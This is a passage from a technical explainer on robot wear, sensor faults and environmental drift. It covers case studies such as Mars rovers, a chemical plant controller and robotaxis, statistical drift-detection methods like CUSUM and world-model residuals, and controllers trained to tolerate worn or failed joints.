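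The collisions could still affect the robots years later if they damaged gears or bearings. With a record of which robots had collided, AGIBOT could check whether those robots wear out sooner, as models of wear and shocks predict.

### Machines that nobody can repair

NASA's Mars vehicles are much better documented than any of these robots. Engineers on Earth can diagnose a fault only from the data a vehicle sends back, and they can respond only by changing its software or how they use it.

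The Curiosity rover landed in August 2012 on six aluminium wheels, whose outer skin is about 0.75 mm thick between the treads. In 2013 photographs showed dents and holes appearing faster than its engineers had expected. Sharp rocks fixed in the ground were puncturing the metal. The team began to photograph the wheels regularly and to choose softer routes. In 2017 it added software that adjusts the speed of each wheel as the rover climbs over rocks, so that the other wheels push the climbing wheel against the rock with less force. In tests on Earth by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the software reduced the load on the leading wheels by 20% and on the middle wheels by 11%.

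Two treads on one of Curiosity's wheels had broken by March 2017. Tests with identical wheels had shown that a wheel with three broken treads has used up about 60% of its life, so the team could estimate remaining life from visible damage. Few operators of factory robots can do the same for a gearbox. The rover was still driving in 2025, after about 35 km. It is impossible to say how much the software contributed, because the team also changed the rover's routes and has no identical rover for comparison.

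Ingenuity, a small helicopter that reached Mars with another rover in 2021, experienced all the main kinds of change except gradual mechanical wear. NASA had planned up to five flights, and it made 72. The extra flights continued into a season it wasn't designed for. Its builders had tested it for air densities down to 0.0145 kg/m³, but the density was about to fall to around 0.012. Lift is proportional to air density and to the square of the rotor speed, so at the usual 2,537 revolutions per minute the helicopter would have lost 17% of its lift. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, explained in September 2021 that the team would raise the speed to 2,700, which recovers about two-thirds of the loss. Engineers could forecast this drift from the calendar, and they adjusted the rotor speed before the thinner air caused a failure.

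In its first Martian winter, the helicopter could no longer keep its electronics warm at night, and in 2022 its inclinometer failed. Before take-off, this sensor measured the direction of gravity, which the navigation software used to work out the helicopter's tilt. Another sensor, used to track motion in flight, could make the same measurement less accurately. The team sent up a software patch that replaced the failed sensor's meaningless data with values from the working one. The fix was quick because engineers had foreseen this failure and written the patch before the helicopter reached Mars.

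Ingenuity's last flight, in January 2024, ended in damage that no patch could fix. The helicopter estimated its speed by tracking visible ground features with a camera, but the smooth sand ripples below it had very few. Investigators concluded in December 2024 that it had most likely landed on a slope with too much sideways speed, and that the sudden tilt broke the rotor blades. The camera and software were working as designed, but the terrain was outside the conditions NASA had designed them for, making this a case of the expansionary kind of virtual drift.

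### A chemical plant through the seasons

In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa used a reinforcement-learning controller to run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously set the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not handle the process. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, kept the controller in use and formally adopted it in March 2023.

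By then the control model had run for most of a year, including summer and winter. Yokogawa reported stable operation and 40% less steam use than under manual control. It also said the same model went back into service unchanged after a shutdown for maintenance and repairs. The frozen policy therefore kept working through recurring seasonal changes, and probably through a small step change as well, since repaired equipment rarely behaves exactly as it did before.

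This is evidence for train-then-fix, but it comes from a single column, and the supplier, Yokogawa, wrote the report. Yokogawa did not publish how often operators took over or how far the equipment's behaviour had shifted, so a year without retraining may mean that the policy was robust or that little changed.

### Forecasts in the spring of 2020

The COVID-19 lockdowns changed demand within days, with no change in the machines themselves. Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review in May 2020 that products related to the virus took less than a week to fill the top ten Amazon searches in several countries. He also reported that bulk orders broke the forecasts in an Indian sauce supplier's automatic stock system, and the company had to call in help.

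For a forecasting model, a lockdown is a shock that leaves new conditions behind. This was real drift, because the same weekday and weather now went with a different level of demand. The earlier relationship partly returned as restrictions eased, so a model that had discarded its older data would have been wrong again.

When COVID-19 lockdowns changed electricity use, forecasters could see their errors quickly because actual demand is known soon after each prediction. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes a model whose parameters were adjusted in response to recent errors. The model also used data from Italy, where the national lockdown had begun about a week earlier. These data provided some information about an event that the French historical data did not contain.

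Accounts like Heaven's have the opposite bias to company announcements, because journalists collected examples of systems that broke and had no reason to report on a stock system that kept working well. The examples show what can happen but not what share of models failed.

### Waymo's cars and a closed freeway

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

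Wear did not cause this. A closure temporarily changes where the cars may drive, so a lane that was legal in the afternoon can be forbidden at night and open again later. Roadworks are common, but a line of patrol cars across a freeway is much rarer. The public record does not include how many closures the cars had handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The incident doesn't contradict that result, since nobody was hurt, but it shows that a car can be very safe on average and still respond badly to a situation that makes up a tiny fraction of its miles. The cars also share one driving policy, so several can mishandle a closure in the same way on the same night. Formulas that treat each mile as an independent trial, including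 the 3/n rule, therefore overstate how much evidence a large fleet provides.

### What company figures leave out

Mean time between failures is running time divided by the number of failures, and announcements usually omit the number of failures. If "minimal hardware failures" at BMW meant two, the robots averaged 625 hours between failures. If it meant ten, they averaged 125 hours, or one failure every 12 or 13 shifts, and a factory manager would plan very differently.

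The fleets are also too young to show wear. Gasgoo cites an estimate that AGIBOT shipped about 9,700 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. The company had only just passed 15,000 in total, so roughly two-thirds of the robots it had shipped were less than six months old. Across the industry, only 18% of the humanoids shipped in that period went to manufacturing and logistics. Most of the others went to entertainment, education, data collection or greeting visitors, where the robots' arms carry little and nobody measures their accuracy.

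BMW is expanding its humanoid tests in Spartanburg and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026), so longer records may follow. More hours alone would not isolate wear if engineers keep updating the software and replacing parts, because the success rate would also reflect those changes. A fixed test would separate these effects better. Operators could run a ten-minute position check like NIST's on the same robots every month, with the same load and a warm gearbox, and log every collision and replaced part. They could then see a joint drifting long before it missed a 5 mm target.

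## Detecting drift and abrupt change

A monthly position check produces a series of measurements for each robot, and the operator needs a rule for deciding when they have changed by more than chance would explain. The operator first has to choose what to measure, because some faults appear in the motor current long before they affect the robot's work, while others never appear there.

### What to measure

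Motor current is the easiest signal to obtain because every joint already provides it, and it can rise with friction before the arm's path changes. It is of little use for detecting a shifted camera bracket or an encoder offset, because neither changes the load on the motor much.

A vibration sensor on the gearbox can reveal a chipped tooth by the knock it makes on every revolution, even if average friction has hardly changed. The sensor is less useful for detecting grease that thickens evenly. The frequency of the knock depends on the joint's speed, so the knock is easiest to detect while the joint turns at a constant speed.

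A friction test cycle gives less noisy measurements than ordinary work because the motion is always the same. *Dynamic and Friction Parameters of an Industrial Robot* (2021) describes such a cycle on two arms of the same model. Each joint turned in both directions at six constant speeds, from 5% to 100% of its maximum. The cycle took about four and a half minutes, and the researchers ran it 24 times per session. Each arm had four sessions on different days, always in the morning after at least eight hours idle. Friction in a cold joint was up to 70% higher than at the end of the session, so two tests are comparable only at the same stage of warming up. A test cycle also interrupts production and misses anything that happens between tests.

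A model's residual, the difference between its predictions and the measurements, can be computed during ordinary work and can reveal a sudden fault within seconds. It is unreliable wherever the model was inaccurate to begin with. If engineers keep refitting the model to recent data, the model will also adjust to slow wear, and the residual will not show it.

Monitoring inputs, such as camera images or the positions of arriving parts, can give a warning before any task fails. But a repainted wall may trigger an alarm even though the robot still works as well as before, and wear on the gripper pads may not show up in the images.

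Task results show directly whether a change matters, but they are slow to reveal it. If a robot's failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures in 1,000 attempts rises from 10 to 20. Chance alone typically moves the count by about three either way, so it takes roughly 1,000 attempts to be confident of the rise. An arm that runs 5,000 cycles a day completes that many in under five hours, while a mobile robot that does 50 tasks a day needs 20 days.

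### The cumulative-sum test

Whatever the signal, a small lasting change is hard to see in any single reading. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become convincing. The operator first records readings from a healthy machine and calculates their mean and standard deviation. Each later reading becomes xₜ, its distance above that mean in standard deviations. Starting from S₀ = 0, the test calculates

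Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h. The allowance k makes the sum tend to fall while the machine is healthy. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long healthy period from building up a credit that would delay a later alarm.

With k = 0.5, the readings 1.5, 0.2, 1.3 and 0.9 give sums of 1.0, 0.7, 1.5 and 1.9. None of these readings is unusual by itself, but the sum is climbing. If the mean has jumped by one standard deviation, the sum gains 0.5 per reading on average, so it takes about ten readings to reach h = 5 (10.38 on average, according to tables from the statistics software company SAS).

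In the same tables, a test that detects only increases averages 930.89 readings between false alarms on a healthy machine. To detect decreases too, the operator runs a second sum on −xₜ, which halves the interval to 465.44. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, also gives 465 for this two-sided test.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. For the one-sided test with k = 0.5, SAS gives these averages:

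| Threshold h | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a one-deviation jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Raising the threshold h by one delays detection by two readings and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, which is usually worthwhile when the concern is wear. An operator who tests each joint of 100 six-joint arms once a day collects 600 readings a day, so h = 5 produces about two false alarms every three days. Using h = 6 reduces that to about one every four days, but the operator detects a real jump two days later than with h = 5. If a single joint instead produces a reading every second, h = 5 gives a false alarm about every 15 minutes.

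Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k for catching a jump of size δ is δ/2. For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of how many times more probable a reading x is after the jump than before it equals δ(x − δ/2). A reading above δ/2 is therefore evidence for the jump, a reading below it is evidence against, and the test adds up this evidence.

A test tuned for one size of jump detects other sizes more slowly than a test tuned for them. In SAS's tables, the settings k = 0.25, h = 8 and k = 1, h = 2.5 have similar average intervals between false alarms, at 737 and 716 readings. The first setting detects a jump of half a standard deviation in 29 readings on average, compared with 68 for the second. For a jump of three standard deviations, the second is faster, averaging 1.9 readings compared with 3.5.

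A simpler rule raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean. JMP, another statistics package, compares this rule with the two-sided CUSUM at k = 0.5 and h = 5. On average, the single-reading rule takes 44 readings to catch a jump of one standard deviation, compared with 10 for the CUSUM, and 155 to catch a jump of half a standard deviation, compared with 38. It also raises more false alarms, one every 370 readings on average. It is faster only when the jump is large. At four standard deviations it takes an average of 1.2 readings and the CUSUM takes 2.0. It therefore makes sense to run both, the CUSUM for wear and the single-reading rule for shocks.

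All these intervals assume that readings are independent and normally distributed. Readings taken seconds apart from a warming gearbox are not independent, because one high reading tends to follow another, and false alarms are then more frequent than the tables suggest. The international standard on these charts, outlined in iTeh's *Control charts*, treats this serial dependence as a special situation. An operator can avoid most of the problem by using one reading per test cycle, or can set h by running the test on past data from a healthy machine and counting the alarms.

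### Slow drift and moving baselines

A jump exceeds the allowance k at once, whereas drift takes time to reach it. If a joint's friction rises by 0.001 standard deviations per reading and there is no noise, xₜ = 0.001t. With k = 0.5, the sum stays at zero until reading 500. After n more readings, the sum is 0.001 × n(n + 1)/2, which passes the alarm threshold of 5 when n = 100. The alarm therefore comes at reading 600, or about 20 months after the drift began if the joint is tested once a day.

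Noise usually triggers the alarm earlier, because chance high readings can push the sum over the threshold while the drift is still below k. The software in Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024) calculates the average delay under drift. But even a healthy joint has nearly an even chance of a false alarm within 600 readings, so after an early alarm the operator still has to check whether the readings have really risen.

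Moving the baseline can hide the drift completely. Operators have good reasons to update it, since seasons, new products and software changes all shift the readings of a healthy machine. But if they reset it to the current level every 100 readings, the gap between reading and baseline never exceeds 0.1 in this example, which is below k, so the sum never grows. The drift would have to be five times faster just to reach k before the next reset. After 5,000 readings, friction is five standard deviations above its original level, and the drift has raised no alarms. Noise will still cause occasional false alarms, which the operator will probably dismiss.

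A monitor needs both an adaptive baseline and a fixed one. The adaptive baseline helps detect sudden departures from recent conditions, and the fixed baseline shows how far the machine has drifted since it was healthy. Only a technician should change the fixed baseline, for example after fitting a new gearbox, and the old baseline is worth keeping for comparison.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, includes both kinds of change. In its gradual-drift test, a factor that scales the robot's dynamics rises steadily over 200 steps to imitate failing lubrication or a stiffening joint. The first steps look almost normal, so detectors that search for single outliers find nothing. A CUSUM suits this kind of change because it adds up small deviations over time. In the regime-switch test, the observations jump by two standard deviations and become more variable,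 and detectors that measure distance from the training data catch this almost perfectly. However, 200 steps is very fast for wear, so a detector with a moving baseline could pass the drift test and still miss a joint ageing over years.

### Residuals from a learned world model

Controllers that learn a model of their surroundings already have a source of residuals. This world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe, and what reward it will receive, after each action. Engineers usually discard it once training ends. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, keep it running after deployment. At every step the model predicts the next 15 steps, and once these have passed, the software calculates the average absolute error

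e = (1/n) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, for i from 1 to n = 15,

where x̂ is the prediction and x the measurement. The average of e over all the observed variables is the observation residual, and the same calculation for reward gives the reward residual. If either one moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the software treats this as a change and starts fine-tuning the controller.

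They tested the trigger on three machines. They halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint on a simulated two-legged walker, and cut the speed of one leg's three motors to a third on a simulated four-legged robot. The software detected both changes quickly, and the clearest sign for the four-legged robot was a large drop in reward. The third machine was a one-tenth-scale model car. When they moved its controller from the simulator to the real car, the observation residual rose immediately and the reward fell soon afterwards.

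Then they put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the observation residual hardly moved. The error in one variable, the car's turning speed, had risen sharply, but averaging over all the variables hid the rise. For example, if 20 variables have independent noise of equal size and one rises by five standard deviations, their average rises by 0.25 of a single variable's standard deviation. The average's own standard deviation is about 0.22 in the same units, so it rises by only about 1.1 of its own standard deviations, well below a limit of three.

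Checking each variable separately would solve this problem but create 20 chances for a false alarm instead of one. Raising the limit from three standard deviations to about 3.8 would restore the original rate if the noise is normally distributed. Domberg and Schildbach report no false-alarm rate for their limit. If readings were independent and normally distributed, one in 370 would trigger a false alarm, or one every 18 seconds at the car's 20 steps per second. Successive residuals overlap, so the real rate will be different, and anyone who lets an alarm change the controller needs to measure it first.

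A single error threshold is difficult to set when a healthy robot's error varies between phases of a task. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025), tripling the gear ratio of the elbow in a simulated arm holding a ball raised the average error from about 0.4 to 1.0. Earlier in the same run, the error had reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was fetching the ball. A threshold low enough to catch the fault would therefore have raised a false alarm during the fetch. Comparing each phase of the task with the same phase in healthy runs avoids this problem.

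They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The residual spiked and then returned to its previous level as the craft steadied itself. Requiring the residual to stay high for some time, as a CUSUM does, would stop many harmless knocks from triggering fine-tuning. The 2026 version can also miss slow wear, because its rolling baseline shifts along with the wear. The experiments did not expose this weakness because they tested only abrupt changes.

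### Testing for a fall in reward

Rewards can be monitored even when a controller has no world model. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test for frozen controllers that repeat a task in episodes of fixed length. The test compares recent episodes with a fixed set of reference episodes, recorded while the controller was working well.

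The obvious statistic is the mean reward, but some moments in an episode are much noisier than others. Their main test instead uses a weighted sum, with weights

W = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹.

The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of the reward at each time step and the covariances between steps, and 1 is a column of ones. If the steps are uncorrelated, each weight is one divided by that step's variance, so noisier steps count for less. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test is more powerful than this one when rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step.

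Weighting each reward by the inverse of its variance can make wear much easier to detect. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and wear reduces the mean of each by 1. The plain sum falls by 2 on average, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the fall is about 1.0 standard deviations. The plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes to give equally strong evidence. Even leaving out the second reward would work better than using the plain sum. Greenberg and Mannor saw this effect in a simulated running robot, where the standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps.

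One method sets the alarm threshold by drawing whole episodes at random from the reference data, joining them into artificial healthy histories, and running the test on each. The threshold is set so that 5% of these histories raise an alarm within 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations inside them, which the standard CUSUM tables ignore. On new healthy data, the false-alarm rates were close to 5%. At 5% per 50 episodes, a robot that completes 500 episodes a day would still have a false alarm about every two days.

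They simulated a pendulum, the running robot and a humanoid, and compared their tests with the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard method for comparing several means at once). When the penalty for movement increased, their tests detected every case, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests missed most. On the pendulum, the plain mean missed even a tripling of the penalty. These results don't show that CUSUM is weak in general, because the rewards were neither independent nor equally noisy.

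The weighted test failed when the researchers lengthened the pendulum's pole, because the most heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell. They therefore recommend running the plain mean, Hotelling's test and a version of their own test side by side, a combination that handled every change they tried. They used up to 10,000 reference episodes, but about 300 gave reasonable results for the running robot, which is a realistic number to collect on a physical machine.

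If the controller is still learning, its reward changes even when the world does not. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri's *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* handles this by using data from two stages of learning to estimate how well one common policy would perform. Each recorded run is reweighted by how likely the common policy was to produce it. If the two estimates differ, the task has probably changed, and a CUSUM accumulates this evidence. The comparison becomes unreliable when the policies from the two stages are very different, because almost none of the recorded runs then resemble what the common policy would do.

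### Estimating when the change happened

A CUSUM alarm comes some time after the change, and engineers who want to retrain a controller need to know which data came before the change. Bayesian change-point detection keeps a probability for every possible start time of the current conditions. Before each new reading, it allows a small probability H that conditions have just changed. It then multiplies the probability of each start time by the likelihood of the new reading given the readings since that time, and rescales the results to add up to one.

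In a simple case, readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for a healthy machine and 2 for a faulty one. H, the probability of a change before each reading, is 0.001. A reading of 2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable from the faulty machine as from the healthy one. After three consecutive readings of 2, the probability that a change has occurred is about 32%. It rises to 77% after four and 96% after five, when the change most likely began at the first of the five. The operator can set the alarm at a chosen probability, but that probability is only as reliable as the assumed H and distributions.

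Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply a detector of this type to a controller's performance. In real deployments, rewards may be missing or late. A welding robot, for instance, may get no reward until someone inspects the weld. For such cases, they propose a substitute calculated only from states and actions. With either the substitute or the expected reward, their detector found a range of changes in control tasks more effectively than the baseline tests did.

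Standard change-point models assume that conditions stay constant between jumps. They can represent slow wear as a series of small jumps, each followed by a new normal level, so they need a fixed reference as much as methods that use a moving baseline do.

### Predicting failure during a task

Robots that work from camera images can fail within seconds, so some monitors are designed to predict whether the current attempt will fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for policies that learn from human demonstrations. FIPER raises an alarm only when both the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain.

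FIPER measures unfamiliarity by training a network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on observations from successful runs. The trained network copies poorly on observations unlike those, so its error serves as the score. FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences and calculating their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading because it is high when a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, even though its plans form two tight groups and have low entropy. FIPER adds up each score over a short window so that one odd image does not set off an alarm.

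The group calibrated the method only on successful runs, 50 for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. Its average accuracy, giving equal weight to successful and failed runs, was 0.78, the highest of the methods they compared. Correct alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum episode length.

That accuracy combines two different rates. FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. If one attempt in 100 fails, about 35 of every 100 attempts would raise a false alarm, and fewer than 3% of alarms would be real. Some of the successful runs had deliberately altered conditions, so false alarms should be rarer in normal work. Even so, a factory could hardly stop the line for each alarm. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 16% of successful runs but also reduced the share of failures caught to 72%.

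Calibration on successful runs can limit false alarms only while new runs resemble the old ones. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* (2025) detector under changed conditions. *SAFE* learns from both successes and failures and predicts failure from the policy's internal features, which lets it work on tasks outside its training. The tests used a real arm facing new objects, clutter and changed lighting. The detector's F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.41 with one policy and 0.75 with another. Predicting that every run will fail would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. Adding runs with altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised the detector's scores to 0.54 and 0.81, so it did better than always predicting failure only with the second policy.

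*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that keeps learning from the outcome of each run. The changes it faces include dimmer light, a moved camera and two simulated forms of wear (weaker finger friction and smaller movements per command). The updating monitor ranked runs by their risk of failure better than a frozen one on four of five test suites. The comparison covered only episodes 21 to 60 after each change, and a shock may do most of its damage in the first 20. The monitor also learns what is normal from a machine that may be wearing out. Its warnings about the next attempt can remain accurate while the failure rate climbs, so someone still has to plot that rate against a fixed reference.

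### Finding the cause after an alarm

An alarm shows that a measurement has changed, but the cause could be a worn joint, a cold joint or a bad sensor. The pattern of residuals narrows the possible causes. In Domberg and Schildbach's 2025 experiments, stronger gravity produced small errors in many variables, while the elbow fault produced a large error in the elbow's speed and little change in the neighbouring joints. But a failing elbow encoder could give the same local pattern. The fingertip sensors gave independent evidence that the arm was moving differently, because they detected that the ball had started bouncing around in the gripper.

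Repeating a reference motion as a joint warms up distinguishes the effects of cold from those of wear. A cold joint's friction falls to its warm reference value within an hour or two, but a worn joint's friction stays above it. After a robot has stood idle for several hours in a room of known temperature, all its parts start at that temperature. Bauer and colleagues say their estimate of the lubricant temperature then works even without a sensor on the housing. Wider free play when the joint reverses also indicates wear, because cold grease adds friction but does not remove metal from the gear teeth.

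A faulty current sensor can also produce readings that look like friction, and the forwards-and-back friction test described earlier can expose the fault. Half the difference between the torques measured in the two directions gives the friction, F. Half their sum gives G, the torque needed to counter gravity, which should not change while the arm carries the same load. The values below are hypothetical, in N·m.

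| Condition | Forwards | Back | Half the sum (G) | Half the difference (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy joint | 50 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Worn joint | 52 | 28 | 40 | 12 |
| Healthy joint, sensor reads 20% high | 60 | 36 | 48 | 12 |

The friction estimate is 12 N·m in both faulty cases, but only the bad sensor raises G, making the arm appear heavier. A heavier part would also raise G, so the load must be the same in every test.

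Some sensor faults produce readings that no real motion could. If a joint's top speed is 180° per second and the controller reads its encoder every 4 milliseconds, the angle can change by at most 0.72° between readings, so a 5° jump must come from the encoder or its cable. A reading that stays constant while the motor is turning the joint is equally suspicious. For subtler faults, the technician needs a second measurement. If two encoders disagree, something is wrong, but the technician can't tell from the disagreement which one to trust. A third encoder or a camera can help identify the faulty one, provided that the sensors don't share a cable or power supply whose failure could affect them all.

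Comparing similar robots helps to identify causes they share. If friction rises in 20 arms on the same morning, the likely explanation is a cold building, a software update or a new batch of parts. If it rises by 2 N·m in 19 arms and by 5 N·m in the other, the extra 3 N·m in that arm needs a separate explanation. Arms of the same model differ even when new, so the comparison should use each arm's change from its own reference.

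This method can also miss wear. Arms installed together and used equally hard will age together, so subtracting the fleet's median removes the wear they share. To detect it, the operator has to compare the median itself with its value when the arms were new.

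## Controllers built in advance to cope with worn or broken parts

Tracing an alarm to its cause can take hours, and many worn joints can still work for years. Engineers can therefore prepare a controller for a range of worn or broken conditions before deployment, so that it doesn't need retraining when one of them appears. The policy's parameters then stay fixed, but controllers differ in how much information they use about the machine's condition. Some use none, some estimate the condition from recent motion, and some receive a separate health value for every joint.

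### One policy for many conditions

Domain randomization requires no knowledge of the machine's condition. The engineer trains the policy in simulation while varying the simulated friction, masses, motor strength, sensor noise and delays. The policy doesn't receive these values as input, so training has to produce behaviour that works reasonably well for all of them.

The earlier friction example shows the drawback of this approach. Holding the joint's speed at 2 takes a torque of 0.2 when the joint is new (b = 0.1) and 1.0 when it is worn (b = 0.5). If the controller applies a fixed torque a₀ plus a feedback correction of 2 × (2 − ω), the speed ω settles at (a₀ + 4) / (2 + b).

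| Fixed torque | Speed of new joint | Speed of worn joint |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for a new joint, a₀ = 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Compromise, a₀ = 0.6 | 2.19 | 1.84 |
| Matched to the actual friction, a₀ = 2b | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The compromise halves the error on a worn joint but makes a new joint run almost 10% too fast. Stronger feedback would reduce both errors, but it can make a flexible joint vibrate.

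Real policies show the same trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges of training variation for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was lowest with the middle range (0.20 m/s), higher with a wider one (0.27 m/s) and highest with a narrower one (0.35 m/s). *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that the best width also depends on the task and the learning algorithm. A narrow range often beat training without variation, but widening it could undo the gain.

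*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. For wear, that means measuring the friction of new joints and of joints due for service, then training across the range between them. A wider range makes sense when nobody knows the machine's condition and failure is expensive. Otherwise, as *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) points out, the extra caution makes the controller perform worse than it could.

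Engineers can also include broken parts in training. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains a policy to handle a joint that suddenly loses power, without a sensor that reports the fault. The tests covered uneven ground in simulation and flat ground with Kyon, a real 68 kg four-legged robot. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) prepares a smaller robot, the Unitree Go2, for four conditions: all legs working, the left front leg disabled, the left hind leg disabled, or both hind legs disabled, which forces the robot to drag its body along.

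### Estimating the condition from recent motion

A controller can avoid the compromise if it can identify the current condition. When a joint moves less than its command should produce, the difference gives information about friction, load and motor strength.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation, which trains a walking policy for a 12 kg four-legged robot in two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 true values, including the payload, the ground friction and the strength of each of the 12 motors. One network compresses these values into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk with those numbers as an extra input. In the second, another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of motion and commands. The real robot can't access the true values, so it uses this estimate, which it updates about ten times a second.

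In simulation, a policy given the true values succeeded in 76.2% of trials, one given the estimate in 73.5%, and a domain-randomized policy in 62.4%. The estimate therefore provided about four-fifths of the improvement over domain randomization that the true values did. Estimating the 17 physical values directly worked worse, at 56.5%. A heavy load and a weak motor can both make a leg lag, and the policy doesn't need to tell them apart if both need the same correction. The eight numbers are therefore of little use for maintenance, where a technician has to decide which part to replace.

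Kumar and colleagues name wear and tear as one reason for their method, but they trained it on motors within 10% of normal strength, and their real-world tests changed the ground and the load, not the joints. Later work applied the idea to two-legged robots, arms and hands. *DexFormer* (2026) describes policies that take the history as input without a separate estimator.

Half a second of history can be too short for an arm. Backlash, for instance, shows up only when a joint reverses, and a long sweep may contain no reversal. *TAM* (Son, Shkurti and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 seconds of history, partly because an arm may barely move for a while or may be pushing on something that hides its own behaviour. Its module adds a correction to each torque command before it reaches the motors, so that the real arm moves as an ideal arm would without any change to the policy. One of the module's inputs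 is a residual, the torque applied in the past minus the torque the ideal arm would have needed for the same motion.

On a real Franka Panda arm, a box-pushing policy succeeded in 10 of 21 trials without the module and 16 with it. A version of rapid motor adaptation succeeded in 11. In simulation, the module took 4.6 seconds to recover from an abrupt change in the arm's physical properties. Extra training on motions it had corrected cut this to 1.7 seconds. Such a delay is often acceptable for an arm, but a walking robot might fall in that time.

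### Fitting a hidden trend

A robot cannot detect some conditions from its own motion. In *Few-Shot Adaptation to Non-Stationary Environments via Latent Trend Embedding for Robotics*, Fujii, Kameda and colleagues (2026) studied robots that must grasp a set weight of chopped green onions or sliced chilli peppers. A depth camera shows the surface of the food but not its moisture or how tightly it is packed, so the same grasp can pick up different weights on different days.

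Their network predicts the weight y from the image x, the depth a to which the gripper goes in, and a short vector z that stands for the hidden conditions. They call z the Trend ID. During training, every sample has its own z, and the software adjusts these vectors together with the network's output layer. In a new session all the network's weights stay frozen. The robot makes five to ten grasps, weighs the results, and the software searches for the z that best explains them:

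z = the value that minimizes Σ loss(yⱼ | xⱼ, aⱼ, z).

If z could take any value for each training sample, the network could store the answers in z and ignore the images. Training therefore penalizes sudden changes in z between successive samples. This suits slow changes such as drying or settling, but an abrupt change, such as a new batch of onions mid-session, would probably take longer to register unless someone restarted the estimate of z.

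The data came from 20 sessions of 45 grasps each, recorded on real robots in three factories. Fujii and colleagues trained on 18 sessions and kept two for testing. The fitted vectors for the two new sessions fell within the region that the training sessions occupied. The paper shows only plots of these vectors, and it doesn't report prediction errors for grasped weight or a comparison with a network that lacks z. A plausible position in the plot doesn't show that the predicted weights were right, so the experiment shows how to apply the procedure but gives little evidence that it helps. The vectors also showed no clear relation to the factory or the food.

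### Telling the policy how healthy each joint is

In the study of weakened joints described earlier, Zhang and colleagues give the policy an estimate of each joint's health. The simulator assigns each joint a health value h between 0 and 1 and multiplies the joint's command by it, so a joint with h = 0.5 carries out half of its command. A network called HealthNet learns to estimate these values by training against the ones the simulator set. The policy trains with HealthNet's estimates as extra inputs instead of the true values, so it learns to tolerate errors in the estimates and can learn to shift effort to the stronger joints.

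They tested four simulated platforms, setting the damaged joints to 70%, 50%, 30% or 0% of normal authority. The last column below gives the share of damaged conditions in which the health-aware policy beat the nominal baseline, which was trained only on healthy joints.

| Platform | Damaged joints | Conditions | Better than nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, a simple two-legged figure | 1–3 of 6 | 6,176 | 92.3% |
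| Go2, a four-legged robot | 1–8 of 12 | 3,680 | 94.3% |
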